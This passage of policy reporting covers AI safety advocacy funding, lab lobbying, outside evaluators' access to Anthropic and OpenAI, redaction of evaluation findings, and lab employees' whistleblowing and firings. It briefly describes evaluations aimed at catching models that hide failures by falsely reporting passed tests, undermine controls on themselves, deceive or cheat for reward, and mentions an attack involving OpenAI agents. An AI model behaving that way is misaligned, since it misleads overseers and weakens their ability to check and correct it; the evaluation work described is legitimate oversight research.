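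CAIP had some modest successes. Congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills in three cases. The changes widened a safety office's powers, protected safety officials' financial independence and gave new authority to agencies able to use it. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases. None of this required a lab's permission. But none of the work produced a major law, and former staff concede that they don't really know how much difference the group made.

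They also accept part of the blame. CAIP hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. Donors could reasonably have chosen to support another group. ARI received $3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024 and later expanded its lobbying, so not every advocacy group failed for lack of money.

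But CAIP's former staff also think donors set the bar for advocacy too high. Donors have a fair reason for caution, because clumsy lobbying can turn an issue partisan or lock in a bad law, while a failed research project usually wastes only its own budget. It is also easier to judge a paper than a relationship with a senator's adviser that may produce results in three years, and the largest funders employ about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy specialists.

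American tax law adds to the problem. A charity organised under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can do only limited lobbying, but its donors can deduct their gifts. A 501(c)(4) social welfare group can lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. Under the rules for 2026, a donor who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a charity gets no tax relief on the first $25,000 (0.5% of income). The other $975,000 saves the donor 35%, or $341,250, so the gift costs $658,750 after tax. If the donor gave that $658,750 to a lobbying group instead, the group would get about a third less than the charity. Many foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching schemes won't give to lobbying groups at all.

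CAIP's closure is therefore poor evidence that advocates need the labs, because CAIP's immediate problem was a lack of support from donors who already cared about AI risk. If the best guesses are right, moving another 2.5% of the community's spending into advocacy would add about $20 million a year and double the advocacy budget. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action total twice that amount. Advocates who can't persuade safety donors to fund political work will find a lab's money harder to refuse.

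After CAIP closed, its former staff knew of no other advocacy group still drafting federal legislation as ambitious as theirs. By late 2026 California legislators were considering emergency powers over AI labs, and CAIP's two years of experience drafting such powers might have been useful to them.

### Access to officials

Six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) paid for 324 lobbyists in the spring of 2026, about three for every five members of Congress. Alphabet alone had 111. CAIP had 406 meetings in all the time it operated, which is about four a week and fewer than one for each member of Congress. Among other nonprofits, PauseAI US, which wants a treaty against building superintelligence, has had more than 100 meetings with state and federal policymakers, and ControlAI has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in four countries.

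No comparable public figure exists for the labs' meetings, because American disclosure forms name the institutions lobbyists contacted but don't count the conversations. Axios reported that Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department in the second quarter. The range of offices matters as much as the number of meetings, because a nonprofit with three lobbyists may build a good relationship with one committee and never meet the officials who will write the guidance.

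Congressional staff have very little time for AI. CAIP's director estimated that an average staffer could spend 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about it. He made that estimate before AI became an election issue, so it is probably too low now. But if staff attention is still anywhere near that scarce, the first group to explain a bill has a large advantage, and a company with someone already assigned to the office will often be first.

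Advisory bodies give executives a more direct way to influence policy. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on a White House council on AI. Issue One also reports that the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety in July 2026. It treats such favours as a return on political spending. That is plausible, but presidents also listen to the heads of very large companies that spend little on politics. Academics can still get seats on other bodies, as they did on California's review of its AI laws.

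### Which shortages matter at each stage

Getting AI onto the agenda takes very little computing power. A campaign needs organisers, writers, advertising and alarming examples, and released models provide plenty of those examples. A nonprofit could pay for the email study above and give legislators a demonstration they would remember. At this stage the community's biggest weakness is a shortage of people with political experience, and its own donors could fix that. But a lab can break news that nobody else has, as Amodei did in September 2026.

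One good lawyer with a technical adviser can draft a bill, unless it needs danger thresholds based on the newest models' test results. Money can't easily replace a lab's help with those. Labs have a bigger advantage over nonprofits when a legislature considers many bills at once. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. Alphabet could assign a different lobbyist to each and have a dozen left over, while a small nonprofit can follow only a few and may miss important changes in the others.

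Contacts and money matter most when a bill comes to a vote, and competing in Washington is expensive. Nonprofits seem to have better odds in state capitals. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other. The Secure AI Project says legislators come to it because AI rules are popular. A few experienced lobbyists can cover much more of a small legislature than of Congress, though companies can hire lobbyists in Nebraska too.

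After a law passes, advertising and votes no longer help much. Enforcing it takes evaluators, computing power and access to unreleased models. Nonprofits are weakest at this stage, and the labs' advantages are hardest to buy. Donors can pay for chips and for training more evaluators, but they can't buy access to unreleased models.

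## What outside evaluators learn inside labs, and what they may publish

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators much more access than before. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, and OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluation groups. Both companies kept some control over what the evaluators could publish, so officials and voters learn less from the new access than the evaluators do.

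### What each kind of access can show

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, because it arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model could do harm before release, while the lab is using it internally. Much also depends on the company's own procedures, such as how staff respond when a model misbehaves, and testers cannot learn about those by questioning the model.

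Suppose an evaluator suspects that a coding agent hides its failures by reporting that a program passed its tests when it didn't. Different kinds of access would let the evaluator test different parts of that suspicion.

| Access | What the evaluator could find out | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How often the released agent hides failures on the evaluator's own tasks | Whether it does the same when nothing looks like a test |
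| A version without safeguards, with its full written reasoning | Whether the agent writes out a plan to hide the failure | Whether the written reasoning is what drives the behaviour |
| Model internals | Whether activity inside the model differs between an honest mistake and a cover-up | How the behaviour arose |
| Training records and earlier versions | When the behaviour began, and whether training rewarded it | What the company knew about it |
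| Internal documents and staff interviews | Whether anyone noticed, and what managers decided | Whatever staff leave out and nobody wrote down |

An evaluator can have extensive access of one kind and none of another. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a version without the usual safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. At Anthropic later that summer, METR saw internal training figures and interviewed researchers. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Its staff could therefore judge how quickly Anthropic's models were improving without having used the newest ones.

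Access is also of little use if evaluators don't know how to use it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, progress could become too fast for anyone to check. People in the field use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the extreme case, in which AI builds more powerful AI without human help.

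METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with employees and studied figures on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also shared its forecasts for a future model. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information.

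Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. METR called it highly uncertain and said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

Part of the estimate rests on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic adapted it from an index by the research group Epoch AI. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tasks were, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 is barely an acceleration. Brinsa notes that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally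 well.

Adding models from every developer brought the figure down to 1.4. METR said this could be because the earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, or because the company's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also went through a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was.

METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On that estimate, if the rate of improvement doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as the biggest. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the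 most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

The interviews helped explain the numbers. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more with AI. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff were asked how much the best internal model sped up their own work, and their average estimate was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run, and the results may be useless.

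As part of the study, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Because the arrangement was voluntary, METR could only tell readers that the check had been dropped. California's SB 27 would require labs to report their split of computing power every month.

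### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its own models. It released one on 14 August 2026 that covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". News outlets reported this, including Benzinga in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

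METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

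The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would also have been true if the factor had been 1.3. A year of research achieves what used to take just under 16 months at a factor of 1.3, and almost 24 months at 1.97. An official with only the public version could not have told which factor was closer to the truth, or known that Anthropic thought it might be above two. But Anthropic believed its central estimate leaned high, so the published wording may have been its honest best guess. The private version mainly added the estimate itself and the company's doubts about it.

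The difference matters because Anthropic has set thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the November assessment and thought Anthropic had already passed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration" (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

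According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the estimate of acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, a small change given the uncertainty. But the internal models also made a lasting change in pace look more likely. With public models alone, a sceptic could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump, with its Mythos model, and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. A regulator would respond differently to a single jump than to a trend. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the others.

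### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow the research. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list in general terms what it had seen but could not describe. Even so, it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

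Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety framework, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. People who want AI to develop more slowly have good reason not to publish the fastest lab's methods. But the same reason could justify withholding nearly everything of commercial value, and Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell whether it redacted more than safety required.

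Cotra had argued in September that evaluators should publish evidence as well as verdicts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, she says the science of keeping control of AI is too young for anyone to certify a company as safe. Researchers first need to know what each lab does and how well it works. Labs rarely share such details with competitors privately, so they learn mostly from what others publish. Publication also lets scientists who don't profit from faster AI development contribute, and it exposes evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the labs.

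Cotra's example of doing this well was METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, published on 26 August. It examined how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together during the attack. METR described its methods in an appendix but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra thought that a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as she could. Readers of the November assessment can't do the same because its best evidence is missing.

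An assessment's subject seems to affect what evaluators can publish more than their contract does. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could redact any part of their review for METR or veto it altogether. Anthropic removed nothing, and its feedback led to only minor changes. METR also stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The November assessment had better terms than the October review, but far more was removed from it. Policymakers worried about self-improvement most need evidence about how fast a lab can improve its models, which is also the evidence the lab has most reason to hide from competitors.

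METR's remaining protection was its right to complain about redactions, but it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise them could affect its future access to companies.

### Two promises about access

On 12 September, Amodei promised outside evaluators near-employee access to Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The White House Accord, which both companies signed later that month, committed them to much less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which a company could keep while giving those partners very little access.

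Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, while Anthropic could still require some redactions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

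- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. They will check whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would give it away.
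- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It may set its own priorities within the agreed access, and it can examine earlier versions of the model and records of what the model did.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks judging whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating for reward.
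- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

The four do quite different jobs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's job looks much like contract work. He also notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company can do valuable safety work as a contractor, but officials should not mistake that work for an independent check.

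### What OpenAI's evaluators may publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI pays for computing power but not for Transluce's work, and anyone Transluce sends needs OpenAI's approval. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can ask to redact non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if these restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

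Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but a stricter rule bars it from publishing any results about such models. That removes much of the public value of giving evaluators access, since anyone can already test a released model. The full findings will go to a safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which can act on them, but legislators and the public will not see them.

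Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal just because a finding makes OpenAI look bad.

Apollo also accepted an unusual rule that it can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a safety check to meet a deadline. If OpenAI refused to confirm this, Apollo could look for evidence of it in the records it is allowed to see. If it found none, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

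OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, because people misremember and a casual remark may be wrong. But the rule gives the company a say over the evidence that would embarrass it most. It could also discourage employees from speaking, because if only three people knew about the safety check, a manager who was asked to confirm the story might work out who had talked.

Employees also can't approach Apollo freely. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to have real permission to talk to staff, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She values interviews because employees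 "help you find your blind spots".

OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside evaluators, said they were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, as its critics say. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which it plausibly does, and did not mention Altman's promise. He still welcomes the programme, because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

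### When METR criticised its host

METR's record offers some evidence that access to a lab does not stop evaluators from criticizing it. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In that report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

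Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, the report left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of the research alone. METR went on to study that possibility in the autumn.

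METR had seen non-public material for the review, but it accepted Anthropic's conclusion mostly because of other evidence. METR's own tests had since shown the model's limits, and there were no public reports of the model automating an important field. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

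METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and that METR had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. An evaluator can criticize a company's reasoning without addressing what the public should see.

### What people have found from outside

METR had good reason to distrust staff surveys. In a randomised trial in early 2025, it gave 16 experienced programmers real tasks and allowed AI tools on only some of the tasks. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they used it. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models, but the gap between the programmers' beliefs and their measured speed still matters. METR needed only tools that anyone could buy to run the study.

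METR's best-known work also needs little privileged access. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of software tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that this length rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It says the resulting chart did a lot to create the impression that progress was speeding up. Labs have often given METR early or free access for these tests, but once a model is released, anyone who can run it and pay for the tasks could make the same measurement.

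Evaluators can evaluate an open-weight model without the developer's agreement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations since 2023. Twelve were partnerships with developers, and the three that METR did alone all covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and the Qwen series.

Outsiders can also learn a lot by reading closely what the labs publish. Most coverage of Anthropic's August risk report led with its higher rating for the danger from misaligned models. The Next Web reported what it considered a more serious disclosure: for about eleven months, Anthropic had not run its bioweapon filters on chats with contractors, 133 million in total. The story required no inside access, but it depended on Anthropic's decision to publish the facts.

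Outsiders can even get some indication from public figures of the number that METR later found in the private report. Anthropic had disclosed that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that each line of code was worth as much as before and that the code was no more verbose. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and there was not enough public data to tell who was right. Access to Anthropic's internal figures let METR test the claim in other ways, although readers can see only some of the results.

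### What policymakers did with the findings

Officials can get expert advice directly from evaluators who have worked inside labs, even if those evaluators can't repeat everything they saw there. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has testified to the US Senate about misaligned AI. METR works with the British government's institute, belongs to California's cybersecurity task force and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.

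Decisions that changed because of a particular report are harder to find. After METR published its account of the Hugging Face incident, Senator Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI and the labs made their promises about access, but the attack was alarming enough that it could have prompted both without METR. METR's more certain contribution was a public account of the incident by somebody other than OpenAI.

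The November assessment prompted calls for action within days. NPR reports that it raised concern about how close the leading companies were to recursive self-improvement, and that some people in the field called for new regulation against the practice. Mowshowitz backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that legislators could read the full report and learn what else the company knew.

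A UK parliamentary committee has asked for the unredacted report. The request is a good test of Anthropic's reason for the redactions. If the company is worried only about helping competitors, it could let legislators read the redacted evidence in confidence, though it might fairly want safeguards against leaks.

The committee can demand papers and witnesses, but British committees struggle to enforce such demands against people and companies abroad. Mark Zuckerberg refused to appear before one in 2018 and faced few consequences. A subpoena from Congress would be harder for an American company to ignore, and the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right to request access to models. Legislators without such powers who want to see what METR saw have to ask Anthropic, as METR did.

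## Lab employees as a source of information and pressure

Anthropic's staff know much of what the company removed from METR's assessment. When a lab won't share such information, advocates can try to get it from its employees. Employees can also report a danger to the authorities, resign and explain why, or stay and push their employer to change. They can lose money or a career by doing any of these, and the company has a good deal of control over how much they lose.

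### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign, and said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

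The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. Former staff rarely criticised the company, and outsiders couldn't tell whether those staff approved of it or feared losing their shares.

A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worried them did not involve breaking the law. They asked the labs to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress concerns about risk and to set up an anonymous channel for raising those concerns with boards, regulators and an independent expert body. If that channel failed, they wanted employees to be able to go public without punishment.

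### What whistleblower laws cover

Legislators have taken up part of that request. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report serious dangers or from using contracts to silence them. In May 2025 a bipartisan group of senators led by Republican Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

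| | California SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security, a security weakness, or a breach of federal law |
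| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues who can investigate |

Suppose an engineer on a product team learns that colleagues switched off a safety check to meet a deadline. Managing catastrophic risk isn't the engineer's job, so SB 53's own protections don't apply. If the company promised that check in its published safety framework, skipping it may break the law, and an older California statute protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency. If the check wasn't in the framework, the engineer has much less protection. The federal bill might help, but only if the danger was substantial.

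Neither measure protects an employee who goes to a journalist, a nonprofit or an outside evaluator. Legislators have a fair reason for this, since a regulator can keep trade secrets and security holes confidential, while a newspaper might print them. But advocates may never hear about a tip to the attorney general, and then they can't use it to argue for a bill. For now, these laws are therefore more useful for enforcing existing rules than for passing new ones. From 2027 the attorney general must produce an anonymised annual report on the disclosures received.

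### The resignations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The next day, Senator Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. By early October, he and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a ban, which Hashim and Irwin considered radical but "gaining traction". Sanders already wanted AI regulation, so Coxon probably gave him an occasion to act rather than changing his mind.

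Very few nonprofit campaigns reach 100 million people, and Coxon did it without his employer's help. But he revealed little that anyone could check, and his complaint was mostly about attitudes. He wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but believed they must win the race because no rival would be as responsible. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, and that he worried about what the pressure would lead to. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, but *Fortune* ran the AP story under a headline about what he saw in three years "at the lab".

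Resignations like this were common by 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that this time two senior Anthropic employees publicly backed the critic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment science (how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried.

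Hubinger's percentage is not inside information. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a similar figure, 10%, for human extinction or something comparably bad after a loss of control over AI. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more useful to a legislator, because hardly anyone outside the company could have made it with authority.

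Joe Benton, who led a safety research team at Anthropic until late August, published *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* on 11 September, sooner than he had intended, because of Coxon's post. Benton (2026) doubts that politicians will restrain AI "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". He writes that a lab could lose control of its systems and the public might never find out. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report near misses as well as accidents, and submit to independent assessments against minimum standards. He also thinks luck is part of the reason Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

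Benton was moving to METR, as was Josh Engels, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Engels had worked on stress-testing the alignment of AI models, according to *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, a profile from the research training programme MATS. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that the two planned to investigate cases where AI systems stray from people's instructions.

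Their move should help outsiders for longer than a viral post would. Skilled outside evaluators are scarce, and someone who has run a team inside a lab knows which records to ask for. Benton can't freely share what he learned at Anthropic, because confidentiality duties normally outlast the job. Much of that information would be out of date within months anyway, but his judgement about where to look should stay useful for longer.

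When METR hires a safety researcher from a lab, the lab loses someone who could object when a team wants to skip a test, and it may hire a replacement less inclined to object. Hashim and Irwin report that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has nevertheless urged lab workers to leave if they put safety first. David Robinson left OpenAI's safety team in October, arguing in an essay that frontier labs should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one human error can't cause a disaster. Whether such people do more good inside a lab than outside it depends on how often their employers listen to them.

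### Brockman's second $25 million

OpenAI's staff seem to have influenced the company's president, Greg Brockman, at least once. Accounts of what he did differ, partly because more than one sum of $25 million was involved. The super PAC Leading the Future had announced $50 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna, half of it in 2025 and half in early 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) shows that the couple paid the first half but never paid the second. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says Brockman "pulled" a $25 million donation, meaning the unpaid half. *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (Everything-PR, 2026) describes a separate $25 million gift from him to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

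OpenAI employees had criticised Brockman's funding of the super PAC Leading the Future as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, though he said he gave the money in a personal capacity. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reconstructs the dispute from internal Slack messages. On 1 June, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed for staff a blog post on the company's politics. In the published version, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction the super PAC had become for them, and that he had no plans to give more "at this time". The message became public at the end of September, after the New York Times obtained it.

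Brockman's apology to his colleagues is good evidence that their objections mattered, but other people were objecting too. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT said in June that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, and the rival super PAC Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from both inside and outside the company. The effect was also limited. Leading the Future and its affiliates still had more than $20 million in mid-October, so a lack of money did not hold them back. The staff had changed how one executive spent his own money, which is much easier than changing OpenAI's position on a bill.

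Staff have leverage because a lab would struggle to replace them, but they don't always use it for safety. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's employees used it to help bring Altman back.

Pressure from within failed at Google DeepMind. A researcher there, turntrout, spent months lobbying against a deal with the Pentagon and resigned after Google signed it. Giving up a government contract costs a company far more than giving up an embarrassing donation. Turntrout's *why i left google deepmind* says that a proposal put to the company during those months was left to "wilt unattended". DeepMind's founders had once made a ban on military use a condition of selling to Google, and Demis Hassabis had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turntrout had hoped that somebody powerful would refuse when it mattered, but concluded that most powerful people would not.

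### Why OpenAI fired three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). All three had recently posted publicly about AI safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped run OpenAI's safety cases and coined the word "pacing", which the organisers of the July letter took for their title.

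The three gave their side the following week in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they followed the working norms of the time and were not behind a leak to the press. They argue that if conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired in October, nobody at the company can tell what is allowed. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes Korbak as saying that the company blamed the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had put its near-term corporate interests ahead of safety.

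OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called the violations a breach of trust and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It also denied backing away from its recent safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

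Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a lab needs such rules, especially when its models could help an attacker. But OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled or who had received it, so outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was proportionate. If Korbak's account is right, SB 53 would probably not have protected him, because the law does not list METR as a recipient.

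Whoever is right, the dispute could make other employees less willing to speak. More than 1,300 lab employees signed the July letter, 394 of them from OpenAI, at a time when signing seemed fairly safe. The three say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They have a grievance, and nobody has measured that fear, but a cautious employee who saw METR's main contact lose his job would have good reason to say less to the next evaluator. In November, OpenAI restricted which employees could talk freely to its new embedded evaluators.

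### How far employees can replace a company's cooperation

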